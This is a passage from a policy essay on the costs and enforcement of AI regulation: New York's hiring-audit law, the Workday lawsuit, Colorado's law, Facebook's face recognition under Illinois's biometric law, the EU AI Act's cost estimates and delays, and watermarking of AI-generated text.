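These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used them in ways the regulations do not cover. Each employer decides for itself whether the regulations apply and does not have to publish or explain its decision, so an outsider who finds nothing posted on its website cannot tell whether it has no tool, an exempt tool or an illegal one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The students may also have missed some documents, since employers put them in different parts of their websites.

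Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, for hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one, although more than 98 percent use software to manage job applications. Much of that software probably falls outside the law, so the gap overstates the number of violations.

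Wright and colleagues' reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96 percent were above 0.8, though a fifth had missing information, mostly about Indigenous groups. These employers had chosen to publish, so the ratios cannot show how hiring tools in general treat women or minorities. The researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to post favorable audits, because their lawyers might consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination. *New Research*, a Consumer Reports article on the study, mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools fall short of 0.8.

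### One violation or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office, New York's financial watchdog, published an audit of that enforcement. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an article by RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates.

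The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants cannot easily complain about a tool they do not know about, so a complaint-based system misses the employers who disclose least.

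If the department found only about one in 18 of the possible violations even at companies that it or the auditors had examined, a typical employer's chance of paying a full year's fines is probably well below one in 27. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but employers would still not have to achieve any particular result.

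### The case for a modest first step

So far New York City's law has given employers little reason to abandon a hiring tool, because they can avoid the law by giving the tool slightly less weight. The law therefore adds too little cost to affect the break-even condition much. It has also given applicants little reason to trust a tool, because an audit with a narrow measure and no minimum result cannot establish that the tool is fair. News outlets nevertheless reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. If applicants believe that, the law may do some harm by falsely reassuring them.

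The law's defenders can answer that a demanding law in 2021 would have had no auditors to carry it out and no agreed method. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment from the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. The 116 audits also gave researchers something to examine. Gerchick and colleagues could identify inexpensive improvements, such as a central public archive and a standard format, because they had seen employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address.

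This answer is reasonable if lawmakers act on what they have learned. The most useful change would be to stop employers from deciding, without telling anyone, that their tools are exempt. The city could require every employer that scores applicants automatically to file a short statement saying whether its tool is exempt and why. This would cost little and help investigators know where to look. A minimum impact ratio would be harder to justify, because the four-fifths rule is only a rough guide and small employers would often breach it by chance.

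### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits could impose a much larger cost than the city does. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose hiring software many employers use. He alleged that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday's customers decide whom to hire, so the first dispute was whether the law applied to Workday. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an "agent" of its customers. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

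On May 16, 2025, the judge let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to join individually. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had only a low bar to clear at that stage. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and federal disability law, and rejected Workday's argument that California law did not protect applicants outside the state, according to The American Bazaar. In September the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring a class action, which would include everyone in the proposed classes of applicants unless they opted out (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)).

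Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In its filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses which features to turn on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

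Her decision could change the cost enormously. If 15,000 people each won a hypothetical $5,000, Workday would owe $75 million. By Workday's own account, the proposed classes could include millions of applicants, and the same award to a million people would total $5 billion. Insurers and investors can't reliably estimate the expected liability while both outcomes are possible.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any claim that a rejection alone shows that the AI played a part. But most applications fail at any employer, so the matching outcomes do not show that the features were harmless either. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert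 did not analyze age because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it, and a New York bias audit would not have supplied it.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024, which would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take steps to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI sued to stop it in April, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

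On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the new law's requirements. A company must tell people when it uses such a system and, if a decision goes against them, explain the system's role within 30 days. Those people can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. People can still sue for discrimination under existing laws.

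Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers more tools than New York's. It applies to systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. An employer could not avoid the law by giving the score slightly less weight than an interview. However, Colorado does not require a bias audit, so applicants will learn that a tool helped reject them but not how it treats people like them.

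The cost of human review depends on how many rejected applicants ask for it. Suppose an employer rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applicants, and each review takes a recruiter, paid $40 an hour, 15 minutes. If 5 percent of those rejected ask, the reviews cost about $5,000, and if half ask, about $50,000. The law requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives the employer grounds to refuse reviews when many people ask.

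Businesses still object to the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Crenshaw also complains that the state has published no estimate of the rules' cost. That complaint is fair, even from a lobby with an interest in delay, because neither side can say whether the rules are expensive without an estimate.

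The start date may not settle when enforcement begins, either. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit, even though the suit challenged the earlier law. By November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) was advising companies to treat January 1 as the deadline.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day. They generally require a company to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person with authority to overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants the exception therefore has a reason to test whether its tool works, which New York's audit does not measure.

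## Facebook's face recognition, shut down in 2021

Facebook users in Illinois sued the company for scanning their faces without permission and obtained a $650 million settlement, which a court approved in February 2021. That November, Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, shut down the face recognition system and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. Within three years, Meta was using face matching again for other purposes.

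### How Tag Suggestions worked

Facebook users can "tag" a friend in a photo, which adds the friend's name and a link to their profile. In 2010 the company launched Tag Suggestions, which proposed the names. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the software found the faces in a new photo, adjusted each to a standard size and angle, converted it into a "face signature" (a string of numbers representing that face), and compared the signature with stored "face templates". Facebook had calculated each user's template from photos in which people had already tagged that user. If the signature was close enough to a template, Facebook suggested that user's name.

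Suppose a signature had only three numbers, and the software accepted a distance of up to 0.3 between a signature and a template. A face in a new photo has the signature (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). Anna's template, (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), is 0.14 away, so Facebook suggests her. Ben's template, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), is 0.93 away, so Facebook doesn't suggest him. A higher limit would find more photos of Anna, but also more strangers who look like her.

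The software had to calculate a signature for every face, including those of people who had never joined Facebook, because it could not tell whose face it was before making the comparison. This later became the hardest legal problem.

Facebook's engineers reported in 2014 that their DeepFace model could tell whether two photos showed the same person 97.35 percent of the time on a standard test, almost as often as people could. Accuracy on a benchmark may differ from accuracy in use, but a wrong tag suggestion did little harm because the user could ignore it. In Meta's announcement of the shutdown, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) wrote that more than a third of daily users had turned the feature on. SAN's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete over 1B faceprints* puts that at about 640 million people. Turning on a free feature is a weaker sign of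 demand than paying for one, but the feature clearly had many users.

### The Illinois law

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting them, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Lawmakers reasoned that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not their physical traits.

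Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual losses if those are larger. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that the person suing does not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

Asking a company's own users for permission costs little, since an electronic signature counts as a release. The larger tuning cost was expected liability (h in the break-even condition), which depended on whether repeated scans of the same person counted as one violation or as a separate violation each time.

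### Counting by person or by scan

The hamburger chain White Castle required employees to scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use its computers, and an outside vendor verified each scan. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, alleged that the company had not asked for her consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. She sued on behalf of as many as 9,500 current and former employees.

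| Method of counting | Violations per employee | Total at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| By person, for collection only | 1 | $9.5 million |
| By person, for collection and disclosure to the vendor | 2 | $19 million |
| By scan, on White Castle's estimate | About 1,790 | $17 billion |

The $17 billion is the company's own figure, and it implies 1,790 violations per employee if all of them were negligent. An employee who scanned a finger once every working day would reach that number in about three and a half years, because each scan could count as both a collection and a disclosure.

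In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices counted each scan as a separate violation. They reasoned that the system has to capture the fingerprint again each time to compare it with the stored copy. The dissenters replied that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, just as a person can disclose a middle name to the same listener only once. The majority added that judges could award less than the full damages and that nothing in the act suggested lawmakers wanted to destroy a business, and it asked lawmakers to make their intentions clear.

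The Illinois legislature amended BIPA in August 2024 so that a person can recover once for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, and once for repeated disclosure to the same recipient. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases that were already pending, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). One plaintiff in that case alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential damages at $7.5 million if the court had counted each scan separately. Under the amendment, he could recover at most $5,000 for the collection.

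White Castle paid far less than $17 billion. It settled for $9.4 million, or an estimated $968 per person (Mealey's, *Judge Gives Initial Nod To $9.4M White Castle Finger Scan Class Action*, 2024). That is almost exactly the lowest figure in the table. The judge gave final approval on August 1, 2024 (Wood, *$9M White Castle Fingerprint BIPA Deal Clears Final Approval*, 2024), one day before the amendment took effect.

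Even a small chance of a large award can be expensive, though. A company that saw a 1 percent chance of owing $17 billion would have an expected liability of $170 million, 18 times what White Castle paid. Hutchinson, in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, welcomes the 2026 ruling as good for defendants because it weakens plaintiffs who threaten to seek damages for every scan. The ruling was a prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and that court could still disagree.

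### What Facebook paid

The Facebook case covered about 6.9 million Illinois users for whom the company had created a face template after June 7, 2011. Counted per person, the damages would have been between $6.9 billion and $34.5 billion. Facebook first offered $550 million, but Judge James Donato refused to approve the settlement, partly because it was so far below the damages in the act.

*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), the order in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the revised settlement, describes its terms. The $650 million settlement came to about $94 for each person covered, but about 22 percent filed a claim, so each claimant was due at least $345. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off for everyone who had not consented to it. Its product manager testified that this would apply worldwide, so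 a law in Illinois, which has about 4 percent of the American population, changed the default for every Facebook user.

Texas sued in February 2022, after the shutdown, over Facebook's earlier use of face recognition. The state's law on biometric data allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only its attorney general can sue. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years.

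Meta could afford both settlements. Together they came to about 5 percent of its 2021 profit of $39 billion, or roughly $2 for each of the billion templates. But Tag Suggestions was free, and any income from it came indirectly, from people spending a little more time on the site. If the feature earned 20 cents per user a year, covering the $2 would take ten years. The possible future cost was far larger. If every country had adopted a law like the one in Illinois, settling for a billion people at $94 each would have cost $94 billion.

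### Why Meta stopped

Pesenti, then Meta's vice president for artificial intelligence, attributed the shutdown to "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention the lawsuits. The $650 million settlement could not be recovered, so stopping could only reduce the risk of future claims. The opt-in setting had removed most of the risk of claims from people who agreed to it, but not from the other people whose faces the software had to scan.

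Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued over photos his friends had uploaded. Meta argued that it could not be expected to get consent from millions of people it had no relationship with, according to Courthouse News. It also said it deleted any signature that matched no user. In June 2024 an appeals court ruled for Meta, reasoning that a face signature cannot reveal the geometry of a face. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, calls the ruling confusing. The case was still undecided in November 2021, so Meta did not know whether it would owe money to people it had no practical way of asking for consent.

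Facebook had other reasons to stop. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* suggests that face recognition was bringing Facebook diminishing returns as consumers lost trust in the company. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had recently leaked internal documents about harm to users, and deleting a billion face templates brought the company rare good publicity.

Liability was probably decisive only because the feature earned so little. Upstart also accepted the risk of lawsuits to keep its model up to date, because the model was its whole business. Meta had no comparable reason to defend a tool that suggested names for photos.

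Restarting would also take little work. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as observing that Facebook was deleting the scans but keeping the DeepFace model. With that model, the company can make new templates whenever it has photos and permission.

### Police sales and false matches

Some companies gave up face recognition business without being sued. In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon banned police from using its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law governing the technology. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, according to The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* (2021).

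The companies made these decisions in response to protesters, customers and their own staff, and police departments were a small part of their business. The Illinois act does not explain the decisions, because it exempts state and local agencies and their contractors. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police, so the decisions changed who supplied the technology more than whether officers had it.

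Errors were the other ethical concern. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that many, when comparing two photos, wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. Accuracy has since improved, and the leading algorithms now find the right person in well over 99 percent of searches with good photos, but false matches are still more common for some groups than for others.

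A system with a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a chain of stores scans a million visits a month, and people on its list of suspected shoplifters make 100 of them. The system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other visits. That makes about 1,090 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000, there would be about 190 alerts, and slightly more than half would still be false. Innocent customers from a group with ten times the usual rate of false matches would be stopped ten times as often per visit.

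The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in neighborhoods with many Black or Asian residents, and that staff followed, searched or accused customers as a result, including an 11-year-old girl who was searched. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In December 2023 the chain accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, while disputing the allegations.

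Rite Aid therefore doesn't fit the argument that good technology disappears because of the burden of tuning it, since nobody had shown that its system worked. Better testing would have helped Rite Aid's customers but would not have solved Facebook's problem, which was lack of consent. The Illinois law requires consent for a face template, however accurate the template is.

### Face matching returns

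In October 2024 Meta announced tests of two new uses of face recognition. The first targets scam ads that use a celebrity's photo to attract victims. When Meta's systems flag an ad as a possible scam of this kind, they compare the face in it with the celebrity's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta confirms that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. The second lets people who have lost control of an account prove who they are with a short video of their face, which the software compares with their profile pictures. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison.

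Meta's return to face recognition was less of a reversal than it looked, because Pesenti had named account recovery in 2021 as a use Meta would keep. Both new uses check whether a face belongs to one particular person. Tag Suggestions matched a face against all of a user's friends, which required keeping a template of each friend.

Texas settled with Meta in July 2024 and Illinois limited damages in August, just before the tests began. These events don't explain the launch, because Meta left both states out of it, along with the EU, Britain and South Korea. In March 2025 Meta extended the tests to the EU and Britain after talking to regulators there. It asked public figures in those places to opt in, whereas elsewhere it had enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The law mainly affected where Meta launched the tests and how it asked for consent.

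Better accuracy probably mattered little either, since Facebook's matching was already good enough for a billion people's photos. The main change was that Meta had more to gain from matching faces. Scam ads annoy users and attract lawsuits, and Australia's consumer regulator had sued Meta in 2022 over ads that used the faces of well-known Australians. Liability was a reason to stop matching faces in 2021, but by 2024 Meta also risked being liable for failing to use a tool that could catch fraud.

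### A real harm and lost uses

The best argument for the Illinois act is that a face template lets whoever holds it identify someone in every later photo, usually without that person knowing. In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that making a template without consent invades a person's private affairs, so users could sue even if they had lost no money. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Facebook Users Can Sue Company* welcomed the decision as the first American appeals ruling to directly address the privacy harms of face recognition. The lawsuit also led to the worldwide opt-in, which no regulator had secured.

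The law also left people who liked the technology without some features. Facebook used face recognition to tell blind users who was in a photo, and could do so for about 4 percent of photos. Pesenti called this feature valuable and acknowledged that the shutdown would remove the names. In Illinois and Texas, Google did not offer its 2018 app feature that matched selfies with paintings. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes its owner's family, in Illinois.

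Supporters of the act can reply that it does not ban anything people agree to. Google could have asked each user for a release, and Meta could have kept naming friends who had opted in, as hundreds of millions of people already had. Meta chose to end the whole system, which neither the act nor the settlement required.

That reply is weaker for products that also scan non-customers. The owner of a robot dog can sign a release, but the dog may scan a visitor before anyone has asked for consent. The per-person limit lowers the cost of such a mistake but does not make consent easier to get. Consent is hardest to get for a device that people wear in public.

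### Smart glasses and strangers

Meta's smart glasses have a camera and connect to an app on the wearer's phone. On June 4, 2026, *WIRED* reported that the app, installed on more than 50 million phones, contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag. The feature would turn the face of someone in view into a signature, compare it with profiles stored on the phone and show the wearer the person's name. Horne (2026) notes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had added core parts as early as January and did not appear to have turned the feature on.

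Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision (SmarterArticles, *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses*, 2026). It removed the code the day after the report (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). No court had ordered the removal, so publicity can still stop the technology, at least for a while. In August, Cox reported on a newly published Meta patent for glasses that identify people and assemble video highlights of an evening (*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, 2026). Companies patent many things they never sell, but the patent shows that Meta has considered the idea in some detail.

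The expected profit differs from that of Tag Suggestions because showing the wearer a person's name could help sell the glasses. The design also follows the preference Pesenti stated in 2021 for face recognition that runs on a person's own device and sends no face data to a server. Keeping the data there may reduce liability as well as protect privacy. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over Apple's face and fingerprint unlocking because the data stayed on phones that the users controlled.

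Unlike Apple's customers, who had scanned their own faces, a stranger on a train has agreed to nothing. The Illinois act covers any person's data, not only a customer's, so SmarterArticles goes too far in arguing that no law protects such bystanders. But the Zellmer ruling may exempt a signature that matches nobody, and the Apple ruling may protect a company whose software does the matching on the wearer's phone. A bystander whom the glasses recognized would have a stronger case than Zellmer, because the stored profile would link a name to that person's face.

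## The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

Officials and lobbyists have argued over the cost of the European Union's AI Act since 2021, but nobody has yet had to pay most of it, because the most expensive duties will not apply until December 2027. In the earlier cases, by contrast, somebody had already paid at least part of the tuning cost as a certification fee, an audit or a legal settlement. One forecast of the Act's five-year cost is about 13 times another, although both are based on the same study.

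### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for a list of sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. They also include AI used as a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. The list covers only particular uses within each area, so software that grades students is high-risk but software that plans a school's timetable is not.

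The table shows five duties of a company that sells essay-grading software and what Commission-funded researchers estimated each would cost an average system per year.

| Duty | What the company would do | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Check that its sample essays resemble those of the students it will grade | €2,763 |
| Records | Write technical documentation and keep logs | €4,390 |
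| Information | Tell schools what the software can and can't do | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | Let a teacher review and overrule a grade | €7,764 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Measure errors and test whether students can trick it | €10,733 |
| Total | | €29,277 |

The company must also manage risks while the software is in use, run a quality management system, register the software in an EU database, and monitor it after sale. It must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the software meets the requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial change. Makers of medical devices usually need a notified body for this check, but most companies with a listed use can do it themselves. Fines can reach €15 million, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and more for very large companies.

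### The study behind the estimates

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the costs in the table in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They listed the tasks each duty would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and multiplied the time by €32 an hour. This came to 343 hours, or €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a data scientist's working year and €5,500 for purchases such as security testing. The total is 17 percent of €170,000, their assumed cost of developing an average system.

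The estimate for human oversight is the least certain. It covers a tenth of a data scientist's time, some software and some training, which might be enough if someone only has to watch for faults and press a stop button. If teachers had to check 20,000 essays a year for five minutes each, the checking would cost about €53,000 at the same hourly rate. Schools would pay for this rather than the company, and it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The study also leaves out legal advice, which small firms are more likely to have to buy.

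Other assumptions push the estimate up. Many firms already test their systems and keep records, so the law adds less to their costs. Renda and colleagues assumed that these practices could save a firm at most half the cost, and they judged how well prepared each industry was mainly by how much data it used. That is a crude measure, since a company can use a lot of data and keep poor records of it. They estimated that the average saving reaches 36 percent by 2025, which lowers the yearly cost per system to €18,629.

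### How the same study produced €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry American think tank. It used the study's numbers, and the study's yearly costs for 2021 to 2025 do add up to €31 billion.

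The table gives that five-year total under different assumptions, using the study's forecast of rapid growth in the European AI market.

| Share of AI systems that pay | Firms do none of the work already | Firms do some of it already |
|---|---|---|
| All | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35 percent | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10 percent | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

The Center's figure is at the top left, and the study's is at the bottom right. Almost all of the gap comes from the share of systems that incur compliance costs. Dividing that share by ten divides the total by ten, while allowing for work that firms already do reduces the total by less than a quarter.

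In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), members of the study team objected that the Center had applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored existing practice. They called the result grossly exaggerated, and they are clearly right about the arithmetic.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10 percent arbitrarily, that sectors containing high-risk uses make up as much as 35 percent of the economy, and that regulators could lengthen the list of those uses. The first point is fair, since Renda and colleagues admit that the true share is unknown and the Commission's own range was 5 to 15 percent, which would put the five-year total between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. But 35 percent is those sectors' share of the economy, not the share of their AI systems that are high-risk. Even if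 35 percent of AI systems were high-risk, the total would be at most €11 billion, about a third of the Center's headline figure.

A Commission official also said that companies have to make their products robust and accurate anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was unnecessary. The official answered that the public's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both positions can be true, because a law that requires what careful firms already do costs them little, and the burden falls mainly on the careless firms it is meant to change.

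Neither side dwelt on a third assumption. The study calls €29,277 an annual cost, but its projection multiplies that sum by the number of systems that each year's AI investment would pay for. If those are all new systems, the projection counts each system's cost only once. Counting the cost every year for all systems built since 2021, for as long as they stayed in use, would raise the 2025 total from €726 million to €2.0 billion, about 2.7 times as much, even with only 10 percent of systems covered. The true multiple is probably smaller, because some of that investment is spending on older systems. Still, this assumption affects the total more than the allowance for existing work, which got far more attention.

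The European Commission's summary of its impact assessment gives a total of only €100 million to €500 million. That is closer to the study's range for 2025 alone, €347 million to €726 million.

### The cost to a small firm

Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without a quality management system, of the kind device makers must get certified, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center added the higher set-up cost to one year's maintenance and reported that a small business could pay up to €400,000. It calculated that this was about 40 percent of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million.

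That sum combines a one-off cost with a recurring one. The 40 percent applies only to the first year, and after that the €71,400 would take about 7 percent. But over five years the same firm would pay between €550,000 and €687,000 for set-up and maintenance, plus €146,000 for the yearly duties in the first table. At the lower total, about €700,000, a firm with 20 customers would have to recover €7,000 a year from each, while a firm with 1,000 customers would have to recover €140.

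Commission staff left the cost of quality management systems out of the official estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), they said that most companies making AI already have such a system and that including the cost would be "misleading". Companies that make lifts or medical devices may well have one, but according to the Commission's own study, small firms were expected to be less likely to, and the expense could keep newcomers out. If 5,000 firms had to build a system from scratch, the set-up alone would cost €1.0 billion to €1.7 billion, a large addition to a five-year total of €2.4 billion.

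An outside expert quoted in the study thought a 100-person company would pay only €80,000 to €160,000. Medical device makers have since reported a median total cost of €50,000 to certify a quality system under the EU's device rules, though many had run one for years. The upper estimate of €330,000 may therefore be too high for most small companies.

### Forecasts in place of measurements

No company has yet met the high-risk duties under the Act's own timetable, so later figures are forecasts too. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (March 2026) estimated the initial cost of compliance at €320,000 to €600,000 and the total at €3.3 billion a year, and reported that companies had dropped AI projects. Bonefeld-Dahl runs DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, and was asking for exemptions for makers of machines and medical devices.

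The €31 billion in the headline is the same amount the Center published in 2021. The €3.3 billion also matches a figure in the 2021 study, which gave it as the highest estimate for the global AI industry in 2025. The study's highest estimate for the EU was €726 million. If the lobby's number came from that study, it is a global cost presented as a European one.

### The Digital Omnibus

Companies had more reason to complain about timing. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonized standards, which specify how to test a system and what records to keep. A company that follows them can presume it complies. Most of the standards were due at the end of 2025 or early in 2026, and the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. European standards bodies were planning about 35 standards, and *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company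 needs 6 to 12 months to put each one into practice.

The Commission responded on November 19, 2025 with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to delay and trim the duties. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), blames late standards and slow preparation by national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It gives no figure for the burden. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates:

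| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

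The law also reduces the number of systems that have to comply. AI features that only assist users or improve performance no longer count as safety components if their failure would not endanger anyone. Most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which will follow the EU's machinery rules instead. They still apply directly to AI in medical devices, although the Commission can now limit duties that repeat equally strict ones in other laws. Companies somewhat larger than the limit for small and medium-sized businesses get simpler paperwork.

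Parliament and the Council refused some of the cuts. The Act lets a company decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls in an area the Act lists as high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register their systems, but the lawmakers kept the requirement and simplified the form. Outsiders can therefore see which companies have claimed the exemption, which nobody can do under New York's hiring law.

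A company that launches after December 2027 still faces every cost of compliance despite the delay. A company that launches earlier can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties, but all of them apply once it makes a significant change after the deadline. In the break-even condition, the cost of that update rises from almost nothing to the full cost of compliance. So some companies will probably postpone improvements, as makers of American medical software do when each change needs a new application.

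### Marking text that a machine wrote

Since August 2, 2026, new systems that generate text, images, sound or video have had to mark their output so that software can detect it. Lawmakers gave systems already on sale until December 2, although the Commission had wanted to give them until February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Separately, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

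Text is the hardest output to mark. An image has millions of pixels that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing, but a sentence has only a few words, and changing one can change the meaning. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the program favor one half. A detector with the key then counts the favored words.

If the nudge makes 60 percent of words come from the favored half, compared with 50 percent in ordinary writing, a 400-word article would contain about 240 of them. An unmarked article would have at least that many only about once in 25,000 times. A 50-word product review would contain about 30, but so would one unmarked review in ten. A stronger nudge would make short texts easier to detect but lose performance by making the writing worse. Paraphrasing the text with another program removes most of the mark anyway. The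 Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, which may be limited for short texts.

### Strict liability from December 9

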